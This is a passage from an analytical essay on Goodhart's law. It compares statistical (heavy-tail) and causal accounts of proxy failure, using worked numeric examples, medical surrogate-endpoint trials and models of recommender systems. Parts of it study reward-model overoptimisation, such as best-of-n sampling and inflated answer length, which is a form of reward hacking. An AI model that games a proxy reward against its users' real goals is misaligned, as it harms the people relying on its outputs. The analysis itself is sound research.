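and any failure that lowers α remains. Retraining would then cure only the part they call extremal, leaving regressional and causal failure alone. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a simulated gold model and found that it did reduce overoptimisation, with the improvement beginning to level off after three rounds. The formula has no such limit, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected it to fail for large k.

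### Thin tails and heavy tails

Gao, Schulman and Hilton noted another possible reason for the bend, which is that the noise in the proxy might not be normal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show how much this matters. They write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy,

M = G + ξ

and in most of the paper assume that ξ is independent of G. They then keep only the options with the highest M and ask whether M and G still correlate among them as that group shrinks. If the correlation goes to zero, further optimisation is useless, which they call weak Goodhart. If it turns negative, further optimisation is harmful, which they call strong Goodhart. The outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

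An invented example shows why. Half the answers are good (G = 1) and half are bad (G = 0). In one case the discrepancy between proxy and goal is normally distributed, with thin tails. In the other it follows Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails. In both cases the discrepancy has mean 0 and variance 3, and the overall correlation between proxy and goal is 0.28.

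| Proxy score M | Chance that the answer is good, thin tails | Chance that the answer is good, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 64% |
| 2 | 62% | 75% |
| 3 | 70% | 75% |
| 5 | 82% | 68% |
| 10 | 96% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 51% |

A good answer scores 10 if its error is 9, and a bad one scores 10 if its error is 10. Under the normal distribution, an error of 9 is about 24 times as likely as an error of 10, so nearly every answer that scores 10 is good. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, it is only 1.5 times as likely. For a score of 100, the errors required are 99 and 100, which are almost equally likely under that distribution. An enormous score is then almost no evidence of quality, and the searcher does about as well as by picking at random.

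El-Mhamdi and Hoang get the same pattern when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows a power law, which has a heavy tail. As the selection threshold increases, the expected goal rises, then falls back to what it would have been without any selection. Along the way, the correlation between goal and score among the selected options turns slightly negative, because with a power law, an option that needs a larger discrepancy to clear the threshold tends to overshoot it by more. For one such law, options with a goal of 0 that clear a threshold of 10 have an average score of 16.7, while those with a goal of 1 average 16.

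They warn that a strong correlation offers little protection. If the discrepancy has a heavy tail, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive at a correlation of 0.9. At 0.99, the threshold is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

Heavy-tailed noise is hard to place in Garrabrant's taxonomy. The proxy is the goal plus independent noise, which fits regressional failure, and the same process links them at a score of 100 as at a score of 1. But the goal also falls when the proxy goes high enough, and in Garrabrant's ball example that reversal marked extremal failure. This weakens the case for reading β as a measure of extremal failure, since noise alone can bend the curve.

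If selecting the option with the highest proxy score brings the expected goal value below the average across options, the discrepancy between proxy and goal must depend on the goal in some way. If the discrepancy were independent noise, a higher goal value could only raise an option's proxy score. It would never lower the option's chance of being selected, so the selected option's expected goal value could not be below average.

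That can happen even with thin tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct and incorrect answers whose scores are both normal. Correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers are more spread out. More samples help at first and then hurt, because the very highest scores come from the more variable group. The incorrect answers catch up at roughly

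n = exp(D²/(2S²))

where D is the difference between the two averages and S is the difference between the two standard deviations. If D is 1 and S is 0.3, this is about 260 samples. If S is 0.5, it is about 7. In simulations where the error was most variable for the worst answers, Gui and colleagues found that best-of-n could do worse than picking an answer at random. In one failing case, the proxy still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

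The optimisation method also matters. Heavy-tailed rewards can cause severe failures in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-n avoids these failures under certain assumptions about the tail.

### Weak, strong and benign

With normal noise, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options goes to zero, yet the goal keeps rising. "Weak Goodhart" seems too pessimistic a name for this case, so *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) tracks the expected goal as well as the correlation, and calls the case benign. It also redefines the other two terms. Failure is weak if the expected goal stays below its maximum however hard one optimises, and strong if it falls to its minimum, so the same case can have different names in the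 two papers.

| Goal and discrepancy | What happens to the expected goal | Name in 2024 | Name in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Goal between 0 and 1, exponential discrepancy | Levels off below 1 | Weak | Weak |
| Goal between 0 and 1, power-law discrepancy | Rises, then returns to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential goal, with the largest errors where the goal is lowest | Falls to 0, its minimum | Not covered | Strong |

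The case in the last row can arise only if the discrepancy depends on the goal, and Majka and El-Mhamdi's main advance is to allow that dependence. In their example, the average goal value is 1 before selection. Once the threshold on the proxy score is very high, raising it tenfold divides the average goal value of the options above it by about 100 for one version of the discrepancy, and by about 10,000 for another with a lighter tail. A heavier tail is therefore not always worse, because the result also depends on which options have the large discrepancies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case in which the goal value falls without limit because the discrepancy has a heavier tail where the goal value is lower.

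If goal and discrepancy are both normal, dependence between them changes the slope but not the conclusion. In the pupil model, for example, the discrepancy is luck minus job noise, and job noise is also part of the goal, so the discrepancy and the goal are dependent. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula gives an expected goal of half the proxy score, the same slope as before.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from these results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot tell in advance where optimisation will start to do harm, that strong failure is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, and that general-purpose AI systems therefore need a limit on how far developers optimise them. Gui and colleagues' work supports the first claim. In one of their simulations, the discrepancy had a tail only slightly heavier than that of a normal distribution, and best-of-n kept improving up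 to 512 samples, even though in theory it must eventually fall back to the average. No finite set of answers can rule out a later fall. The second claim has much less support. Failures in the real data were rare, although 32 samples hardly counts as strong optimisation.

### Bringing causation back

These results have a serious limitation because they depend only on the joint distribution of proxy and goal. The employer's two worlds have the same joint distribution, so Majka and El-Mhamdi's scheme would classify both as benign, even though typing in higher marks improves job performance in only one of them. Studying the tails cannot reveal this difference, however much data is available.

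Some of the same researchers have studied this problem in *On the strength of goodhart's law*. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude there that a model that learns from causally structured data without accounting for that structure ends up with a proxy misaligned with the true goal. They distinguish classic confounding, which involves a common cause, from a new structure they call "mirror confounding" and a "cascading" structure adapted from earlier work. Each consists of a goal, a proxy, the variables the model learns from and, in some cases, hidden variables. This brings causal structure into the formal study of proxy failure, but they attribute the failure to what a model learns rather than, as Garrabrant did, to what somebody does.

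A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggests how the statistical and causal accounts fit together. A recommendation algorithm repeatedly offers a user content, represented by a number, and asks whether the next item should be higher or lower. The user's taste drifts towards whatever the algorithm has shown. The designers choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm by testing them on a simulated user, but the simulation underestimates how easily taste drifts. Proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.8 across all versions. Yet the version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scores only 986 on the goal, while another version scores 56,539.

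The discrepancy in this simulation appears to have a heavy tail, so the statistical account correctly classes it as dangerous. The tail comes from a feedback loop between the algorithm and the user, which the designers modelled badly. The failure is extremal under Garrabrant's sampling test, because the designers only selected among existing algorithms. But the algorithm changes the user, which is closer to the second meaning of "causal", where an action disturbs a relationship. Someone who knew only the shape of the tail would know to select less aggressively, but not that the model of the user needed fixing.

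The 2026 conference talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* goes further and rejects correlation as the thing to study. The speaker was very probably Naftali Weinberger, a philosopher at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy who works on causal models of dynamical systems. The programme of ICML's *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* workshop, held in Seoul in July 2026, lists Weinberger as an invited speaker.

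In the talk's example, Watt's governor adjusts the supply of steam to match the demand. Optimising a proxy also relies on feedback, since the optimiser proposes a change, checks whether the proxy improves, and continues. According to the talk, this is useful only while improvements in the proxy match improvements in the goal. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, had already argued that it is a mistake to think of such mechanisms as holding a quantity constant. A governor can respond only if the engine's speed changes.

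Matching and correlation give opposite results in two of the earlier school examples. The teacher who adds 4 points to everybody's mark leaves the correlation intact but does nothing for job performance. The school that drills all its pupils to the same understanding destroys the correlation but raises both marks and performance. A test based on correlation would therefore pass the teacher and fail the school, even though only the school improves performance.

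Matching also lets us use measurements to distinguish the two kinds of failure. If someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal, the goal doesn't respond even at first, whereas in an extremal failure it responds at first and stops later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's plots of gold score against proxy score provide such measurements, but each plot covers only one method of optimisation. Matching depends on the route as well as the proxy, so a school that has seen marks and performance rise together through drilling can't infer from this how typing in higher marks would affect performance.

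## A true causal link that saturates or reverses

Garrabrant's 2017 post illustrates extremal failure with sugar. Humans evolved to like it because, for their ancestors, more sugar went with better nutrition and survival. People today can get as much as they want, and many eat enough to harm themselves. Sugar did nourish those ancestors, so it was a cause of their health and not a mere correlate. But as intake rises, the benefit levels off and then turns into harm.

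A commenter under the post objected to this example. The commenter argued that the taste for sugar served to collect calories, and that an ancestor who found a Twinkie (a cream-filled snack cake) would have been better off for eating it. On this view, nobody has since learned to fool the signal, and people have an unlimited preference for something whose benefits are limited. The commenter wanted to separate "hackable proxies" from accurate proxies whose users have misunderstood the underlying reality. The bright colours of fruit seemed to the commenter a better example of a hackable proxy, because they used to indicate vitamins and breeders have since learned to produce them for their own sake.

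Garrabrant answered that the example worked because a Twinkie would have been valuable to an ancestor. Humans "learned" that sugar is good in an environment that had little of it, and the lesson failed once they became good at obtaining it. The commenter then denied that extrapolating beyond one's data is a case of Goodhart's law, and limited the law to cases where the signal or the thing of value stays in its familiar range but the signal no longer predicts the value, as when artificial sweeteners provide sweetness without calories. Garrabrant agreed that a mismatch between past data and present conditions is not always Goodhart's law. He counts it as one when the mismatch arises because someone's optimisation has made the proxy large.

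The two were partly talking about different links. Sweetness indicates calories, and calories improve health up to a point. A sweetener breaks the link between sweetness and calories, while overeating goes past the point where calories help. Someone who drinks diet soda for energy has raised the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, which is a causal failure in the 2017 sense. The commenter's definition would therefore keep causal failure and drop most of the extremal category.

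Garrabrant's condition keeps the extremal category, but whether a case belongs in it depends on how the case came about. A shipwrecked sailor with only a cargo of sugar to eat suffers the same harm, by the same mechanism, as someone who eats too many cakes, but the sailor's case is excluded because nobody was optimising for sugar. This seems acceptable, since Goodhart's law is about optimisation.

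### A curve with a peak

Suppose that a proxy M causes a goal G, with no common cause, and that

G = 4M − 0.2M²

A decision-maker has records only for values of M from 0 to 3. G is 0 when M is 0 and 10.2 when M is 3, so a straight line between those points has a slope of 3.4. Within that range, the line differs from G by at most 0.45, so a little noise would hide the bend.

In a second world, a common cause X determines both variables, with M = X and G = 4X − 0.2X², and M has no effect on G. The records look the same as in the first world. If the decision-maker raises M in a case where X is 2, X stays at 2.

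| M after the push | G predicted by the line | G if M causes it | G if X causes both and stays at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no push) | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 34 | 20 | 7.2 |
| 17 | 57.8 | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 68 | 0 | 7.2 |

If M causes G, raising M from 2 to 3 raises G by 3, and raising M further keeps increasing G until M reaches 10. When M is 20, the line predicts a G of 68, but the true value is 0. If X causes both M and G, raising M from 2 to 3, or by any other amount, does not increase G. In Shovelain and Bagiński's terms, the decision-maker makes a functional error in the first case and a structural error in the second.

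The bottom row also shows that acting on a mere correlate can be the less harmful mistake. It wastes the effort but leaves G at 7.2, while acting on a real cause can destroy everything the decision-maker had. But a real cause also leaves a wide margin for error, because G is higher anywhere between 3 and 17 than at any point in the records, even though the line is badly wrong over most of that range.

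Under Garrabrant's sampling test, the failure at M = 20 is extremal when M causes G, because a case that reached 20 without a push also has a G of 0. The useless push from 2 to 3 is a causal failure when X causes both M and G, because a case that reached 3 without a push has a G of 10.2.

The test is harder to interpret when someone sets M to 20 in the common-cause world. A case that reached an M of 20 without intervention would have an X of 20 and a G of 0, so the prediction of 68 fails for sampled cases too. That points to an extremal failure, but changing M by any amount would also have had no effect on G. The decision-maker has made both mistakes, and finding one with the test doesn't rule out the other.

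Manheim and Garrabrant might not call the first world's failure extremal. They write in their 2018 paper that the mistakes behind a causal failure can also come from insufficient data or a change in regime. On that reading, a person who raises M to 20 suffers a causal failure and a person who selects an existing case with an M of 20 suffers an extremal one, though both have overlooked the same bend. But they also define causal failure as an action that makes the relationship collapse, and raising M to 20 doesn't change the curve. The definition seems a better guide than the remark about mistakes, and it gives the same result as the sampling test.

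### Causes that hold over a limited range

The philosopher of science James Woodward's account of causation gives a good reason to think that a relationship can be causal even if it reverses at high values. On this account, a generalisation that relates two variables describes a causal relationship if it is invariant, meaning that it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on those variables. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) uses the term "domain of invariance" for the range of changes under which the generalisation holds, and does not require this domain to include every intervention.

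One of Woodward's examples comes from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo. On a flat, dry road, a driver can establish an accurate relationship between how far the accelerator is pressed and how fast the car goes. A hill, a headwind or a different fuel would disrupt this relationship, and so would pressing the pedal hard enough to break the mechanism. But the driver can use the relationship to control the car where it holds, and Woodward accepts it as a shallow explanation of the car's speed.

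A barometer is different, because atmospheric pressure causes both its reading and storms. Woodward imagines someone who nails the dial at randomly chosen readings. The correlation between readings and storms does not hold under any such intervention, large or small, so it has no domain of invariance.

Woodward therefore sets a threshold for a relationship to count as causal, which the barometer does not meet, and recognizes degrees of invariance above it. This fits the two kinds of Goodhart failure well. In a causal failure, as Garrabrant first defined it, no intervention on the proxy would have worked. In an extremal failure with a real cause, some interventions work, but the decision-maker chose one outside the domain where the relationship holds. So saturation limits a causal claim but doesn't refute it.

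The standard for being a cause is low. On a simple version of the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, one variable causes another if some intervention that changes the first also changes the second. M meets this standard in the example above, even though G is 0 both when M is 0 and when M is 20. An experimenter who compared only those two values would wrongly conclude that M has no effect.

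The usual physical example is a spring, which pulls back with a force proportional to how far it is stretched (Hooke's law). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes this law as invariant over some range of extensions, beyond which the spring breaks. Similarly, Newton's law of gravity fails where the effects of general relativity become important. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, says that friction is proportional to the force pressing two surfaces together only until that force becomes very large. A relationship that breaks down at very large values can still be causal at ordinary ones.

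Strictly, a domain of invariance belongs to a description of a link, not to the link itself. "Each unit of M adds about 3.4 to G" holds for values from 0 to 3, whereas the quadratic formula holds everywhere. Woodward compares the ideal gas law with the van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. The corrected equation holds wherever the simpler law does, and in some conditions where it fails. A decision-maker who discovers that the curve bends makes the same sort of correction, without changing any belief about what causes what.

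On the quadratic curve, lowering M from 20 to 3 brings G back to 10.2, but a spring stretched out of shape no longer follows its old law even at small extensions. Stretching it changed the mechanism, which is the second meaning of "causal Goodhart", from 2018. The spring still counts as extremal under the sampling test, because a spring found at that extension would also have lost its shape. So pushing a real cause too far can fit either heading if the damage is permanent, but only the extremal one if the effect is reversible.

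### Raising HDL cholesterol

Medicine has some of the best evidence on what happens when people deliberately change a proxy, because researchers can assign treatments at random and count deaths. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as a blood test, that doctors use as a proxy for the goal, an outcome patients care about.

People with more HDL cholesterol, the "good" cholesterol carried by high-density lipoprotein, have fewer heart attacks. Several companies therefore developed drugs that raise it by blocking CETP, a protein that exchanges fats between HDL and the particles that clog arteries. One of them, dalcetrapib, raised HDL by about 30% in early trials without affecting LDL ("bad") cholesterol or blood pressure, so it came close to testing the effect of raising HDL alone.

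According to the review *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, the large trial of dalcetrapib, dal-OUTCOMES, compared the drug with a placebo in 15,871 patients who had recently had a heart attack or similar emergency, and followed them for a median of 31 months. HDL rose by 31–40% from its starting value on the drug and by 4–11% on placebo. The trial counted heart attacks, strokes, unstable angina, cardiac arrests from which doctors revived the patient, and deaths from coronary disease.

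The drug made no detectable difference. Another review, *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events*, gives a hazard ratio of 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.16. A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, and 1 means no difference, so the data are compatible with a reduction of at most 7%. The trial ended early for futility, after 71% of the expected events.

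The patients started with an average HDL of 42 mg/dL, so a rise of 31–40% took the average to between 55 and 59, an ordinary level for a healthy adult. That is still within the range where more HDL goes with fewer heart attacks. The result is what one would expect if HDL were a correlate of good health rather than a cause of it, and it doesn't look like a saturating link.

Results from a single drug could mislead, because the drug might have a harmful side effect that cancels a real benefit. An earlier CETP drug, torcetrapib, increased deaths and cardiovascular events, and nobody knew why when its trial stopped. *Obicetrapib*, a review of the whole class, reports that researchers later traced the harm to effects of the molecule unrelated to CETP, such as higher blood pressure and levels of the hormone aldosterone. The later drugs do not have these effects.

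Dalcetrapib lacked those side effects but still did not help, and neither did other ways of raising HDL. Evacetrapib raised it by 133% within three months, and the hazard ratio was 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11). Niacin, a vitamin that raises HDL by 14–20%, had no effect on cardiovascular events when added to a statin and had serious side effects, according to the design paper for REVEAL, a trial of a fourth CETP drug, anacetrapib. Fibrates, which raise HDL by 5–10%, had mixed results. It is unlikely that each of these treatments had a side effect just large enough to cancel a benefit.

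In REVEAL, anacetrapib did reduce major coronary events, by 9% over roughly four years among about 30,000 patients. But the drug also lowered apolipoprotein B, a protein on the particles that clog arteries, and the review that reports the dal-OUTCOMES result attributes the benefit to this. Dalcetrapib barely changed apolipoprotein B. Evacetrapib lowered it by 15.5% without any benefit, which fits this explanation poorly, though its trial had a median follow-up of only 26 months.

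LDL cholesterol is a good surrogate for coronary events and strokes. In trials, lowering it by 1 mmol/L for four to five years reduced these events by about a fifth, and lowering it further reduced them further. If the benefit levels off, it does so at LDL levels below those reached in the trials.

### The level reached or the means used

High blood sugar in diabetes and low haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) in kidney disease are harder to classify. Correcting each does some good, but correcting them more aggressively led to more deaths or cardiovascular events in large trials. The causal link may truly reverse, or the harm could have come from the extra drugs doctors gave to reach the more ambitious targets.

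The ACCORD Study Group (*Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes*, 2008) randomised 10,251 patients to two blood sugar targets. The proxy was HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. One group aimed for less than 6%, which is about normal for people without diabetes, and the other for 7.0–7.9%. They reached medians of 6.4% and 7.5%. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years because 257 patients in that group had died, against 203 in the other, a hazard ratio of 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46). The intensive group had slightly fewer of the events the trial was designed to count (heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, taken together), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

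If low blood sugar itself had killed these patients, the extra deaths should have been concentrated among those who reached the lowest levels. *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* (Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues, 2010) found the opposite in the ACCORD data. Within the intensive group, the risk of death rose with average HbA1c, and it exceeded the risk in the standard group only among patients whose average stayed above 7%. This is evidence against a link that reverses at low average levels. It doesn't prove that the drugs caused the harm, because patients whose blood sugar resists intensive treatment may already be sicker. Average HbA1c could also fail to reflect brief episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, which were more common in the intensive group.

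*An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* describes the design of the haemoglobin trial, CHOIR, which enrolled 1,432 patients with chronic kidney disease and haemoglobin below 11 g/dL. Doctors gave epoetin alfa, a drug that stimulates red blood cell production, and aimed for a haemoglobin of 13.5 g/dL in one group and 11.3 in the other. They counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and hospital stays for heart failure over a median of 16 months. The trial was large enough to detect a 25% reduction in these events with the higher target.

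Instead, the higher target increased them. *Time-updated patterns of hemoglobin and hematocrit and the risk of CKD progression*, a later study of kidney patients, cites a hazard ratio of 1.34 (1.03 to 1.74) and no significant gain in quality of life. It also reports a doubt about the result, because the group with the higher target happened to have more patients with a history of high blood pressure or bypass surgery, and more severe heart failure. This imbalance matters because the confidence interval comes so close to 1.

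Even if the harm is real, it's unclear that the level caused it. *Erythropoiesis stimulating agents and reno-protection*, a meta-analysis, gives the figures that CHOIR's patients actually reached:

| | Lower target | Higher target |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin at the start (g/dL) | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Haemoglobin reached (g/dL) | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| Average weekly dose of epoetin (units) | 6,276 | 11,215 |

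The group with the higher target received almost 80% more of the drug, but its average haemoglobin was 12.6, well short of its target of 13.5. Strippoli (2010), *Effects of the dose of erythropoiesis stimulating agents on cardiovascular events*, points out that in observational studies, kidney patients with haemoglobin between about 11 and 13 survive longer than those between 9 and 10. So the higher-target group, which did worse, had an average within the range linked to longer survival. However, those studies don't show that 12.6 is better than 11.3, and survival could already start to fall between those two levels.

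Later analyses found more deaths and cardiovascular events among patients who received higher doses. But doctors increase the dose when haemoglobin doesn't respond, and a patient who doesn't respond may have inflammation or another serious illness. So the dose could be a mere correlate of the harm, just as haemoglobin could be a mere correlate of health. Strippoli noted that no randomised trial had tested the dose itself, and designed one that would assign dialysis patients to a fixed high or low dose with no haemoglobin target. *Low versus high dose erythropoiesis-stimulating agents in hemodialysis patients with anemia*, the report of that trial, did not settle whether the dose causes the harm, because the trial enrolled far fewer patients than planned.

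The *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease*, written for British kidney doctors, suggests applying its haemoglobin targets only to patients who take drugs like epoetin, not to those who receive iron alone. This implies that 13 g/dL is not dangerous in itself, because if it were, the limit should apply however the patient reached it.

If the high haemoglobin level did the harm, the link from haemoglobin to survival reverses and the failure is extremal. If the drug did the harm, a kidney patient who reached 13 g/dL without it would be fine, so the failure is causal by the sampling test. The test is hard to apply because few patients with advanced kidney disease have that much haemoglobin without treatment, and those who do probably differ in other ways.

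Harm from the drug isn't quite what Garrabrant meant by a causal failure either, because haemoglobin itself might help these patients. Woodward requires an intervention on a variable to affect the outcome only through that variable, and gives the placebo effect in a drug trial as an example of a violation. A drug that raises haemoglobin and separately causes strokes also fails this condition. CHOIR was a proper experiment on treatment targets but not an intervention on haemoglobin in Woodward's sense, so it doesn't show the expected outcome under do(M = 12.6).

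Side effects can make a causal link look as if it saturates when it doesn't. Suppose each extra gram of haemoglobin per decilitre adds 2 points of health, and each unit of a drug removes 1 point through side effects. The first gram takes one unit of the drug, for a net gain of 1. The second gram takes three units, because the patient's response is weakening, for a net loss of 1. A doctor who plotted health against haemoglobin would see a rise and then a fall, although haemoglobin is equally beneficial throughout. CHOIR's averages do not show the dose per gram rising in this way. They work out at about 5,200 units per gram gained with the lower target and 4,500 with the higher one. But averages can hide a minority of patients who needed very large doses.

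### How medicine sorts failed surrogates

Medical statisticians developed their own lists of reasons why surrogates fail, independently of the literature on Goodhart's law. The best known, in Thomas Fleming and David DeMets's *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), has four entries, and later trials provide examples of some of them.

| Why the surrogate misleads | Example | Corresponding Goodhart failure |
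|---|---|---|
| It is not on the causal path of the disease | HDL cholesterol, as far as the trials show | Causal |
| The disease has several causal paths, and the treatment affects only the one through the surrogate | A drug lowers one risk factor in patients with many others | None exactly; the benefit is real but may be smaller than expected |
| The treatment works by a path that does not go through the surrogate, or the surrogate is insensitive to its effect | A useful drug leaves the blood test unchanged | None, because the surrogate hides a benefit |
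| The treatment has effects that are independent of the disease process | Torcetrapib and blood pressure | Causal by the sampling test, though the surrogate may still be a real cause |

This list separates a useless proxy from a harmful means, while Garrabrant's "causal" category includes both. It has no entry for a surrogate that works up to a point and then stops, perhaps because a typical drug trial compares one dose with a placebo, and two points are too few to show a bend in a curve.

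Tyler VanderWeele's *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (2013) studies the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment raises a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes outcomes worse. VanderWeele proves that this requires at least one of three conditions: the surrogate and the outcome share a common cause, the treatment harms patients through a route that doesn't involve the surrogate, or the treatment fails to raise the surrogate in some of the people whom a higher surrogate would help.

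A saturating link can produce the paradox through this last condition. Take the curve G = 4M − 0.2M² again, with half of the patients at M = 2 and half at M = 15. Their outcomes are 7.2 and 15, so a higher M goes with a better outcome. A drug has no effect on the patients at M = 2 but raises the others from 15 to 17, which lowers their outcome to 10.2. The average M rises by 1 and the average G falls by 2.4, even though there is no common cause and the drug has no side effects.

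If the drug had instead raised everyone's M by 2, the patients at the low end would have gained 5.6 and the others would have lost 4.8. The average would have improved slightly, so reporting only averages would have hidden the reversal. VanderWeele's conditions therefore cover saturation only in terms of which patients the treatment affects, whereas an extremal failure in Garrabrant's sense depends on how far someone pushes the proxy.

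### When more of a good thing leaves less of another

A proxy can also do harm at high values even if its own contribution to the goal never weakens, because pursuing it can use up something that other parts of the goal need. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a robot that changes the world on behalf of a human. The human always wants more of several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

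Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities can sum to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose those two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total value of 16, and nothing can fall below 0. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach 0.

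Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could reduce that attribute a little more and use the freed resources to raise one that is in the objective. They also prove that the result can be arbitrarily bad when, for any level of value, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. In that case, for any given level, optimising the proxy eventually brings the total below it if the lowest possible value of a neglected attribute is low enough.

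The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, uses a simpler example to test this. There are two good things, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. Total value is x + y, neither can be negative, and the limit on resources is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best achievable state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose we can measure only x, and start from x = 3 and y = 3. If we raise x and lower y only when we have to, the total changes as follows.

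| x | Highest affordable y, up to 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first there are resources to spare, so x can rise without reducing y. After that, each further gain in x reduces y by more than the last. At x = 4 and y = 2, a small gain in x already reduces y by four times as much. Maximising x lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25, even though more x is always good in itself.

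Neth argues that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition does not explain failures like this one. It is too weak, because it says only that harm would occur if the neglected attribute could fall far enough. The example satisfies the condition, but someone who starts from x = 2 and y = 2 sees the total rise from 4 to 4.25, because the lower limit on y prevents further loss. The condition is also too strong, because it excludes every measure of value that has a lower limit. If we convert the total into a score between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states, the condition fails, yet maximising x is as bad a policy as before.

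Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every best feasible state, at least one neglected attribute is above its minimum. If it holds, maximising the proxy won't give the best result, but the result may still be better than the starting point. Actual Balance requires that some neglected attribute is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state where it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves us worse off than we are now. The start at (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, since no feasible state with y = 0 has a total above 4.25, but the start at (2, 2) does not. The danger therefore depends on how much of the neglected attribute there is to lose, which seems right. Neth acknowledges that the results concern only the long run, not how soon the decline begins.

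By the sampling test, the failure at x = 4.25 is extremal, because any feasible state with that much x has almost no y, however it came about. In Garrabrant's ball example, a limit on what is feasible likewise overrides a relationship that held within that limit. In a model that leaves out y, the total rises and then falls as x increases, like the curve for M, but once y is included, the contribution of x is a straight line and the damage comes from losing y.

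The effect of raising x also depends on the starting point. From (3, 3), raising x a little increases the total, as one would expect of a real cause. From (4, 2), which has the same total, raising x by any amount lowers it. An experimenter who raised x slightly there would see the total fall and might conclude that x was only a correlate of value.

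## One feature in both categories: the length of a language model's answer

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal Goodhart. In the extremal example, longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, so the reward model scores longer answers higher without limit, even though extra length stops improving quality at some point outside that data. In the causal example, length correlates with quality only because informative answers are both longer and better, so rewarding length does not improve quality.

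Both examples are hypothetical, but according to a footnote, optimised models in other experiments wrote very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

A small, controlled change in length should distinguish extremal from causal Goodhart. Suppose an editor lengthens a 100-word answer to 120 words, still an ordinary length, and changes nothing else. Quality should rise if length itself makes answers better up to a point, but stay the same if length and quality only share a cause. Lengthening the answer to 5,000 words would be a poor test, because the result should be disappointing in either case.

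In the extremal example, though, length only "indicates" quality, and a common cause would be enough for that. Taken literally, both examples could describe the same reward model. Informativeness makes answers both longer and better at ordinary lengths, and the correlation breaks down beyond them. The examples conflict only if the extremal one means that length itself makes answers better.

### What it means to change only the length

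"Changes nothing else" is hard to define for a text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer states facts in 20 words each. The most useful fact is worth 10 points to the reader, the next 9, and so on down to 1, and any further facts are worth nothing. The answer also loses 3 points for every 20 words, because they take time to read. An answer with the five best facts has 100 words and is worth 40 − 15 = 25 points. One editor lengthens it by adding the next-best facts, and another by padding it with empty phrases.

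| Length in words | Value with added facts | Value with padding |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 120 | 27 | 22 |
| 160 | 28 | 16 |
| 240 | 19 | 4 |

As an answer grows longer through added facts, its quality rises, levels off and then falls, while padding never improves it. On a strict reading of do(length = 120), only padding counts as an intervention on length, because the editor who adds facts changes the common cause, informativeness. But a language model that gets more reward for longer answers can lengthen them by adding either facts or padding.

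If a reward model scores long answers too highly, optimising against it will produce answers that are too long. Whether this failure is extremal or causal depends on how length affects the goal, not on how it affects the reward model's score. The goal may be people's ratings, or it may be correct and useful answers, in which case ratings are just another proxy.

### Reward models and AI judges

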